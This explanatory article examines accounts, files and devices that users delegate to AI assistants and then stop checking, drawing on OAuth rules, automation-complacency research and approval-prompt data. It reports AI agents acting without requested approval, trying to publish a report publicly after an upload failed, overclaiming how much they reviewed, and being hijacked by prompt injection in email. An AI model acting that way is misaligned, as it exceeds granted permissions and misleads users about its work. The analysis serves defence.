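# Accounts, files and devices that users hand to AI assistants and never check

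## What a neglected delegated resource is

A neglected delegated resource is an account, file store or device that a person has let an AI assistant use and then does not check. It may be a mailbox, a cloud drive, a bank account, an old laptop or a set of cameras. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can read mail, edit files and operate a web browser, and much of this work relies on access that someone gave them earlier, sometimes many months before.

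The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the assistant acts, which lawyers and economists call the principal. An assistant here is an AI system that can act on the user's accounts, files or devices as well as answer questions. A delegated resource is any account, file store or device that the user has let the assistant read, change or control. It becomes neglected when the user does not inspect at least one of its contents, its activity and its access settings. For example, someone who reads their mail every morning but has never looked at the list of programs connected to the mailbox is neglecting its access settings.

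A grant is a decision that gives the assistant one or more permissions on a resource. Its scope specifies which operations the assistant may perform on which data. A token is a digital credential that lets software use a grant without the user's password. Standing access stays in force between tasks until someone withdraws it.

Ruth Calder is an invented user who has made five grants to one assistant over the past sixteen months.

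| Resource | What the assistant may do | Age of the grant | Ruth's own use since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox | Read, send, delete | 14 months | Opens it daily |
| Cloud drive with 38,000 files | Read, write, delete | 11 months | Opens about 200 files a year |
| Second savings account | View; transfer up to $500 a day | 9 months | Has never opened it |
| Old laptop, still switched on | Full control | 16 months | Has never opened it |
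| Home hub with cameras and a door lock | Control | 6 months | Uses only the lock |

### What happens after "Allow"

Ruth's mailbox grant began with a consent screen. Most large online services handle such grants through a standard called OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that the standard replaces, in which people gave outside services their passwords. The service had to store the password and could reach far more of the account than it needed. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other service as well.

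OAuth puts tokens in the password's place. For Ruth's mailbox the steps run roughly like this:

1. The assistant's software sends Ruth's browser to her mail provider's website, with a list of the scopes it wants: reading, sending and deleting mail.
2. The provider has Ruth log in and shows her the consent screen. She clicks "Allow".
3. The provider sends back a code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. Ruth's password never reaches the assistant.
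4. The assistant's software attaches the access token to each request, and the mail server checks the token before it carries the request out.
5. The access token expires. The assistant's software presents the refresh token to the provider and receives a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token too. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

Ruth takes part in step 2 but not in any later step. According to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, software that asked for "offline access" at the start can refresh its access tokens without user interaction.

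OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when a refresh token expires, as Watson (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard. Watson distinguishes how long the user's authorization lasts from the refresh token's timeout, which limits how long software may hold the token without exchanging it. In the draft's example, a user authorizes ten days of access and the provider sets a seven-day timeout. Software that keeps exchanging its token has access for the full ten days, while software that waits until day 8 loses it. Because the timeout depends only on the software's activity, an assistant that checks a user's mailbox every hour will never trigger it, however long the user stays away.

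Google's rules are similar. Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, a software vendor's support page, lists the events that stop a refresh token from working. These include withdrawal by the user, six months without use, and a password change if the token covers Gmail. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that a new password cuts off mail access. So Ruth could accidentally end the assistant's access to her mailbox by changing her password. The list includes no such effect for a token that covers only a cloud drive.

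Permission granted on a device may not depend on a token that expires. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on the user's files. Once a Cowork session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, a user could end the access permanently only by uninstalling the app or, where the operating system allowed it, by revoking the permission there.

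### Actions, results and the state of the resource

Ruth can check a single action, such as an email the assistant proposes to send, or a finished result, such as a summary, a booking or a reorganised folder. She can also open the resource itself to see what it now contains and who can reach it. For the drive, this means looking at the files, the sharing links and the list of connected programs. Approval prompts let her check actions, and reading the assistant's output lets her check results, but neither shows her the state of the resource.

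Four of the five agents that Michael and Roesner tested at least sometimes asked the user to decide on actions as they came up. Each prompt concerns one proposed step, so if Ruth approves forty file moves one by one, she still hasn't reviewed what the drive looks like afterwards. Prompts also don't cover changes that come from elsewhere, such as a stranger's email or a sharing link that a former client still has.

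Assistants can also act without asking when the user expects a prompt. Users of the Claude chatbot can choose "Always allow", but Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking even under "Needs approval". When they questioned it, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions and opened Gmail freely. Seeing no prompts is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened in the mailbox.

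Result checks have a different weakness, because the result is often the assistant's own account of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares how much of a set of files an agent read with how much its report implied it had read. One experiment covered six models, five scenarios and 1,200 runs. In half of the runs, the agent had to divide the work among other AI agents, called subagents. The agents then read a larger share of the material, but the reports of incomplete reviews were still misleading. If Ruth asks whether the contracts on her drive are in order, the assistant may confidently say yes without having opened them all. Even an accurate result, such as a correct invoice, is little evidence about anything else on the drive.

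People seem to understand an assistant mainly through what they can see of it, as participants often did in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners. The same is probably true of Ruth, who sees prompts and results.

None of this means she should read the whole drive, which would take her about 630 hours at a minute a file. Access settings are much quicker to check, since a typical account lists its connected programs on one page.

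### Choosing not to look, forgetting, and never knowing

Ruth does not open the savings account because she handed it over to avoid having to think about it. This neglect is deliberate, and up to a point it is what delegation is for. She left the laptop running for one long job, put it on a shelf and forgot about it. She gave the assistant control of the home hub so that it could work the door lock, but she clicked through a single screen and never learned that "control" included the cameras.

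*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports how often people forget or don't know about the access they have given to ordinary connected apps. The researchers surveyed Google users, then had 214 of them install a browser extension that read the list of apps on their accounts. They showed each participant up to three of those apps. Of the 143 people with at least one app, 33% could not recall authorizing at least one of the apps shown, and 49% had not known that at least one of them could access their account data. In the first survey, 95 of the participants who later installed the extension had answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they had ever granted an app such access, but 52 of those 95 had done so.

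Fading memory may explain less of this than one would expect. Participants recalled their oldest app slightly more often than their newest (81% against 74%), though the difference was not statistically significant. They also tended to have used the oldest app more recently, which may be why they remembered it. The survey also cannot fully separate forgetting from never having known, because someone who clicked without reading will later answer much like someone who read and forgot. One participant recalled of the consent screen, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." Others had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find that it still had access to their account. Few would have found out on their own, because about four in five of those with apps rarely or never reviewed them.

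What would help depends on why the resource is neglected. A reminder that the laptop is still running would probably be enough for Ruth to deal with it. A reminder about the home hub would help only if it mentioned the cameras. She would most likely dismiss a reminder about the savings account, because she chose not to look at it, so that account needs terms that are safe even if she never checks it.

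### What can go wrong

On the cloud drive, the main danger is that mistakes build up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. They gave a model an editing task and then its reverse, such as splitting a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging those files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. They ran ten such pairs in a row, each starting from the previous pair's output. After these twenty edits, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average, through scattered but severe errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, scored 96.8 out of 100 after two edits and 80.9 after twenty. Early scores did not always predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

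Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation, so the 25% figure doesn't predict what will happen to Ruth's files. The way the damage grows is still relevant to her, because an edit to a damaged file usually keeps the damage, and a person who checks after the second edit will find little wrong.

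Ruth is also unlikely to find the damage by chance. Suppose the assistant has damaged 100 of the 38,000 files, scattered at random, and she opens 200 files in a year. The chance that she opens at least one damaged file is about 1 − (1 − 100/38,000)^200, or 41%, and she would still have to notice the error. If she mostly opens recent files and the damage is in old ones, the chance is lower.

The mailbox could expose Ruth's data to outsiders. Anyone can email it, and the language models inside assistants do not reliably distinguish the text they are processing from instructions they should follow. A stranger can therefore hide an instruction in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. Because Ruth's grant covers reading, sending and deleting, the assistant could forward her tax return and then delete the sent message, and she would see no sign of it when she looked at her inbox each day.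 An assistant can also expose data without an attacker. Michael and Roesner cite, among the dangers of agents, a September 2026 *Guardian* story about Meta's agent Muse, which gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

An assistant can use a resource such as the home hub for purposes the user never set. Google describes a scope as controlling the resources and operations that a token permits. The scope does not record why the user agreed. Ruth wanted the door unlocked for deliveries. If the assistant starts using the cameras to work out when she is at home, and plans her appointments around that, every request it makes is within scope. The best-known case of this kind is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which did not involve an AI assistant. As Balash and colleagues recount, a personality quiz had used its connection to Facebook to collect detailed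 personal information from millions of quiz-takers and their friends. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, which Ruth's grant for the hub does not do.

Delay can make any of these harms permanent. The savings account's limit of $500 a day allows transfers of about $135,000 over nine months, if the account holds that much. Banks set deadlines for disputing a payment, many cloud drives empty their trash after a few weeks, and backups overwrite older copies. A deletion that Ruth could have reversed within days may be final by the time she finds it, and she cannot count on the assistant to reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) identifies rollback as the rarest capability. Nobody has looked at the laptop for sixteen months, so if something went wrong there in the second month, Ruth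 would not know which backup to restore.

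## Why people stop checking an assistant that usually works

Most of the harms Ruth faces grow while nobody notices them. Anyone who designs or judges an arrangement like hers therefore has to estimate how often she will check it and how much she will notice. Researchers studied this in control rooms and cockpits decades before AI assistants existed. They use the term "automation complacency" when people monitor an automated system that usually works less closely, and so miss its failures.

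### Supervising machines that seldom fail

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants where automatic control had taken over the routine work. Engineers had installed the control system because it did the job better than the human operator, but they then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor a system for rare faults. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers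 without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the fault becomes noticeable only when it is too late to correct. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". AI assistants' failures are often hard to notice, because a good assistant looks for ways around obstacles. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives an example from inside the company. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt. If it had gone through, the user might well have seen only that the report was now online.

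### The gauge experiment

Bainbridge argued from vigilance research and industrial practice. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they considered the first direct evidence that complacency makes people miss failures (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). In two experiments, forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges.

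*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the research, describes an experiment with 24 adults. In each ten-minute block, sixteen malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre, and the computer corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block. The experimenters told all the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for catching its misses.

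The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people whose computer varied in reliability caught more of its misses than people whose computer had constant reliability. After the fourth block, the first group caught over 80% of the misses, while the second group's detection rate stayed low. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in the 1993 paper that the gap became substantial at about 20 minutes. Ability doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without a computer's help. The more successful group also didn't neglect its other work, as its steering and fuel management were no worse.

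For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the computer stopped catching faults, leaving all sixteen in each block uncorrected. The constant-reliability group improved but never reached the level of the other group, so even this complete failure did not fully restore their attention.

People whose computer steadily caught 56% of the malfunctions were no better at finding the ones it missed than people whose computer steadily caught 88%, although they had more than three times as many to find. This suggests that people become less watchful when a computer performs consistently, even if its performance is mediocre, though the subgroups were small and a real difference could have gone undetected. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was watching the gauges did it very well, however reliable the computer was. They lapsed when they had other tasks as well, and Ruth handed over her mail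 and files so that she would have time for other things.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They found that both groups are also prone to automation bias, a related tendency to follow a faulty automated aid or fail to act because it gave no warning, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A reminder in an assistant's interface to check its work is an instruction of this kind, so designers shouldn't expect it to help much.

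Better assistants may make the problem worse for a while. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* uses self-driving cars as an illustration. If a car makes the right decision 99% of the time, its driver has to grab the wheel every day, and so stays alert and in practice. If it is right 99.99% of the time, the driver has to take over one day in a hundred, and by then has stopped watching. If it is always right, the driver can safely relax. The gauge experiment did not test reliability anywhere near 99.99%, but Parasuraman and colleagues expected the same difficulty between 99% and 100%.

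### Approving a dangerous command

Each of Ruth's approval prompts stops the work and requires her to make a decision, but that may not avoid the vigilance problem. Anthropic tested how well people make these decisions in Claude Code, a programming agent it sells. It published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated reviewer by default, so it had a commercial interest in the result it found.

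A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer, a classifier that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

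Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier let through. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If human and machine errors were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, at their usual rate of 13.6%, but they caught 6. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so multiplying the two miss rates would not give the miss rate of the combination.

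The 13.6% may be too low for someone like Ruth, because the testers were not protecting their own files and may have assumed that a test environment could come to no harm. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a request to forward an email can look ordinary. Both of these differences would push the figure up. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the older research, but Anthropic's article does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing was not random, people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in more than fatigue.

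The 89% figure is also incomplete, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and the article doesn't give the rate at which this one wrongly blocked safe commands in the study. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. On attacks that the testing company Apollo Research designed to defeat it, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

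Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Another AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one.

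In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that the same people do read and object when the question is worth their time. Many others avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

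In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this "approval fatigue" to the older work on automation. They point out that the user of an agent has two jobs, getting something done and supervising the agent. The people in the gauge experiment were in the same situation. They also argue, citing studies of critical thinking and deskilling, that long use of AI wears down the skills that supervision needs. This is a position paper's claim about months and years of use, whereas Anthropic's data cover a decline within one session.

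Prompts are also becoming rarer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A designer who relied on Ruth's clicks would then lose a check that was catching little, and would need to find out what the classifier covers.

### Reviewing work that looks finished

A user who ignores prompts may still read the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people review the work of a coding agent whose errors had been planned. Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that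 the checks covered only basic functions. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The share fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so neither round's percentage is a general rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes.

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 missed cases with a confidence rating (79%), they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking users whether they are satisfied with an assistant's work is a poor way to find out if they have checked it. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8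 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Laziness explains few of the misses. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk that came from the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
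| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss is between the first two rows. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks. Ruth makes a similar check when she asks the assistant whether her drive is in order.

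Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers, of whom there were only seven, 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about experts, since knowing the subject helps people interpret what they see but gives them no particular reason to look.

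An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, though only briefly. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). Only six people were in that second group, and one more success would have doubled its rate. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But overall, participants caught about two in five silent defects both before and after the visible failure. If alertness had just returned to normal, the second group should have caught about that many too, so part of its low score is probably chance. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It would be unwise to assume that one bad experience will keep a user careful for long.

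The study's conditions may also have made people more suspicious than they would be at home. Two of every three programs were wrong, and one participant began the second round thinking there "might be a trap in the questions". But another said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. In interviews before the experiment, people likewise described checking important work more carefully than trivial work.

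### When looking rarely is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to treating a missed failure as a lapse. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing, "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They wrote that the real fault may lie in poor system design.

They start from the fact that attention is limited. A person with several things to watch should look most often at those that change quickly or would do the most harm if they failed, and only occasionally at a very reliable one. Even a person on the best possible schedule will miss failures that begin and end between looks. In the gauge experiment, malfunctions lasted ten seconds, so a participant who looked at the gauges every twenty seconds would catch about half of those the computer missed. If steering and fuel deserved the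 rest of the participant's time, catching only half would not be a fault. A low detection rate therefore shows complacency only if we know how often the person should have looked, and the experimenters had set no such standard.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation, assigned penalties to departures from it, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. The evidence for complacency was mixed. According to the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify looking less. People with constant, highly reliable automation also incurred higher penalties than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse.

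The objection is correct about the word, and it matters in practice. If Ruth's second savings account held $300, the most sensible choice could be not to open it all year. Even if it held more, how often she should check would depend on how often problems arise, how much harm they do while they last, and how much effort checking takes. A designer who blames her for not looking hasn't weighed these factors.

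A checking schedule that is best for one person may still be a poor one for everybody else. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who can process only limited information and must choose which situations to plan for. These people end up unprepared for improbable events, especially when the right response is unlike anything they do in normal times. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also work out when society would be better off if people thought harder about such events. In Ruth's case, if the assistant leaks a client's letter from her mailbox, the client suffers much of the harm, and Ruth has no reason to count that harm when she decides how often to check.

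### Resources that send no failure signal

The argument for rare checking assumes that the person knows roughly how often the system fails. Ruth can know this about her door lock, because a courier who can't get in will ring her. Nothing similar would alert her to mistakes with old files on the drive or transfers from an account she never opens.

Hearing nothing about a resource is good evidence that it is fine only if a problem would probably have come to light. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking there is a one in five chance that something has gone wrong with a resource, and then hears nothing for months. If she had a 90% chance of hearing about any problem, her estimate should fall to about 2%. If she had a 50% chance, it should fall only to about 11%. If she had no chance, as may be true of the savings account if the bank sends no alerts, it should stay at 20% no matter how long she hears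 nothing. In practice, months without news of a problem are likely to feel reassuring in all three cases.

The gauge experiment had a mild form of this problem. A malfunction that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds, and the green light stayed on throughout. Participants therefore learned about the computer's misses mainly by catching them. Someone who checked less would find fewer misses, could conclude that the computer was more reliable than it was, and might then check even less. The published results do not show whether people reasoned this way, but the display gave them little information to correct such a mistake.

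A near miss sometimes warns railway workers that a practice is unsafe. Aerossurance recounts a British investigation of one near Doncaster in May 2015. The workers had already walked back along a line open to trains without incident, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The near miss showed them that the earlier safe walk was weak evidence. Ruth gets no such warning when files on her drive are damaged. Her experience with the first few edits would not help much either, because in tests by Laban and colleagues, models with almost equal early scores later had very different ones.

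Moray and Inagaki's defence of the operator therefore holds for Ruth, but their case for rare checking does not carry over to such resources without more information. She cannot choose a good checking schedule from her own experience, because she learns almost nothing about the failure rate from it. Somebody has to tell her the rate or limit the possible loss so tightly that the rate hardly matters.

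### Users who are not there

In all of these experiments, the material to be checked was put in front of the person. The gauges were on a screen facing the participant, the dangerous command appeared in a box that the tester had to answer, and the programmers could not go on to the next task until they had dealt with the current one. The results measure how badly people check under those conditions, not how often they open a savings account or an old laptop when nothing requires it.

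The chance that a user notices a problem in time is the chance that they look in time multiplied by the chance that looking reveals the problem. These studies provide evidence only about the second factor. The nearest evidence for the first is the survey by Balash and colleagues, in which about four in five people with connected apps rarely or never reviewed them. If one user in five looks in time, and a look reveals the problem two times in five, as it did across both rounds of *Looks Fine to Me*, users would catch 8% of problems. Both inputs come from other settings, so 8% is only a rough figure for planning, but even if every look revealed the problem, users would catch only 20%. Ruth has not looked at the laptop in sixteen months, so paying closer attention when she checks other things would not help her notice a problem there.

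The second factor probably also falls when people are away, although none of these experiments tested it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without that preparation, an operator who had to act quickly had only minimal information to go on. Ruth will open the laptop with no such preparation. She may find forty scheduled jobs running and be unable to tell which she asked for.

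## Taking stock of what the assistant can reach, and how that access grew

Ruth can't decide how often to check the laptop, or whether to leave it connected, until she knows what the assistant can do with it. She remembers granting access five times, but she did so on five different screens over ten months, and no single page lists all the grants. She needs an inventory with a line for each way the assistant can reach her accounts, files or devices.

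### Making the inventory

The assistant's own settings page is the obvious place to start, but it may omit access that Ruth gave through another app or left on a device. A more reliable order is this:

1. Open the account page of every provider (the mail company, the drive company, the bank, the maker of the home hub) and copy down each program that has access.
2. Open the assistant's settings and copy down its connections, its saved "always allow" rules and any old sessions that still have permissions. Mark every mismatch with the providers' lists.
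3. On each device that the assistant controls, look for stored tokens, saved passwords, key files and browsers that are still signed in to an account.
4. List the scheduled jobs, both on the devices and in the assistant's own scheduler.
5. For each connection, write down which other agents and which other people can use it.
6. For every line, record the purpose, the scope, the date of the grant, the assistant's last use and the user's last inspection.
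7. Read the lines together and look for combinations that allow more than any one line does.

The review starts with providers because they check each token and decide whether to accept it. Deleting the assistant's app from a phone does not change the provider's list of connected apps. An unfamiliar name on that list is worth looking up, since some assistants reach a user's accounts through another company's service and may appear under that company's name.

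The provider's list of connected programs also has gaps. If the assistant works through a browser where Ruth is already signed in, its activity looks to the provider like Ruth's own, and the list may not show the assistant. The list also leaves out saved rules, which tell the assistant when to ask permission, because the provider isn't involved in them. Steps 2 to 4 cover these gaps.

The purpose column should contain what the user wanted at the time, in the user's own words. If Ruth cannot fill it in, she has probably found a grant she no longer needs. A participant in the Google study by Balash and colleagues asked for a pair of dates similar to the two in Ruth's record. The participant wanted the account page to show when the user last used each app and, next to it, when the app last used the user's data. Google's page had no record of last use at the time of the study, so Ruth may have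 to search the assistant's history or write "unknown". The inspection column should also specify what she inspected, such as the contents or the access settings.

In an organisation, an administrator can do part of the first step for everyone. Google gives administrators a central list of its Workspace work agents, which are AI agents that run inside an organisation's Google accounts. Such a list won't include a rule that an employee saved on a laptop, so somebody still has to ask employees or examine their machines.

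### Ruth's inventory

Ruth's five grants look like this once she has filled in the columns.

| Resource and age of grant | What Ruth wanted | What the grant also allows | Assistant's last use | Ruth's last inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox, 14 months | Sorted mail and draft replies | Sending and deleting | This morning | Inbox today; access settings never |
| Cloud drive, 11 months | One tidy folder of contracts | Changing or deleting any other file | Last night | About 200 files in a year; access settings never |
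| Second savings account, 9 months | One small transfer a month | Up to $500 on any day | Eight days ago | Never |
| Old laptop, 16 months | One long job, now finished | Everything else on the machine | Last night | Never |
| Home hub, 6 months | Door opened for deliveries | Cameras | Unknown | Lock today; the rest never |

Some of what she finds doesn't fit in any of these rows. The laptop has forty scheduled jobs, and she recognises only one. Another copies her whole cloud drive to the laptop every night, which explains why the assistant used both the drive and the laptop last night. The activity on the drive grant had nothing to do with her contracts. Her bank password is also saved in the laptop's browser.

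That password adds to the assistant's effective authority, which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines as every operation on every resource that an agent can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. Ruth's savings grant allows transfers of up to $500 a day, but if the assistant opened the laptop's browser and logged in to the bank as Ruth, only the bank's own limits for her would apply. If the bank confirms logins with a code sent by email, the assistant could read the code in her mailbox. Ruth never agreed to larger transfers, and reading any one of the three grants would not show her that they were possible.

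A well-behaved assistant would not do this, but someone who had taken control of it through prompt injection might. Step 7 is mainly a precaution against such attackers. Parkinson and colleagues point to the "lethal trifecta" of private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. A single hidden instruction can turn an agent that has all three against its user. Ruth's mailbox has all three by itself, and the drive grant adds 38,000 files that an attacker could tell the assistant to send.

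### How few people keep such a list

Balash and colleagues provide direct evidence on how people treat the lists they already have. In their first survey, in spring 2021, 52% of 432 people recalled giving an outside app access to their Google account. A browser extension then showed what access 214 of them had actually granted.

The 143 people with at least one connected app had six on average, though the median was three and one person had 49. The apps had held their access for an average of 285 days (the median was 142), and the oldest grant was almost seven years old. When the researchers asked them how often they reviewed their apps, 80 people answered "rarely" and 35 "never". These two groups make up 80% of the 143, although the paper's summary gives 79%. Only 26 people reviewed their apps monthly or yearly.

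The researchers also had all 214 participants explore Google's page of connected apps for one minute. Later in the survey, about half said they intended to change a setting, 76 people wanted to remove at least one app, and about 95% wanted a reminder to review the page at least once a year. These were stated intentions, and the researchers caution that participants may have given the answers they thought were expected.

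Balash and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's answers about their newest app, their oldest app and one chosen at random, to find out what made them want to remove an app. The odds of wanting to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if the person had either used it in the past month or considered its access beneficial, with each factor measured separately. The odds were almost six times as high if the person wanted to change which data the app could reach.

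An app's number of permissions made almost no difference, and the age of the grant had no clear effect. Concern about the app's access had no statistically significant effect either, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. People seem to judge a grant mainly by whether they still use the app or device. By that standard Ruth would remove the laptop, which is the right decision, and keep the home hub, because the lock works every day. She would keep the cameras along with it, unless something made her read the scope.

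The sample was younger than the general population, and all the accounts were with Google. The most common permission concerned activity in Google's games service, which is very different from letting an assistant send mail. People may watch an assistant more closely than a game, but this is uncertain because participants were more concerned about apps seeing their personal information than about broader access to email, calendars or cloud storage.

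### Broad access from one click

Permission creep is the growth of access beyond what current tasks need. Much of it happens when users consent. Google announced finer-grained permissions in 2018, but in September 2021 Balash and colleagues found that services such as Dropbox and Zoom still asked users to accept all the requested permissions or none. Users could later reduce an app's access on Google's page only by removing the app. Of the people with apps, 61% had at least one permission they considered unnecessary.

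The provider's reputation also makes users more willing to click. One participant wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," although Google had no partnership with the apps.

Defaults can widen access before any user sees a consent screen. By default, Google's work agents can request access to all of an organisation's Google data. The default setting for all agents offers only full access or none, so an administrator who wants to limit agents to specified data must do so agent by agent. Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, writes in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that in most Microsoft 365 set-ups nothing stops an employee from connecting an AI assistant to work email.

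A breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, began with access that an employee granted to an AI product. In June 2025 the start-up Context.ai had released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let those permissions take effect in the company's Google Workspace.

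In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder on its servers. It stopped the intrusion, hired investigators, told one affected customer and shut the product down. On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably also taken some users' tokens and had apparently used one of them to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel's bulletin on the incident (Vercel, 2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, the settings a hosted program needs, which often include passwords and keys. Variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive" were readable. Vercel advised customers to treat any secrets in those variables as exposed and replace them. It closed the incident on 16 October.

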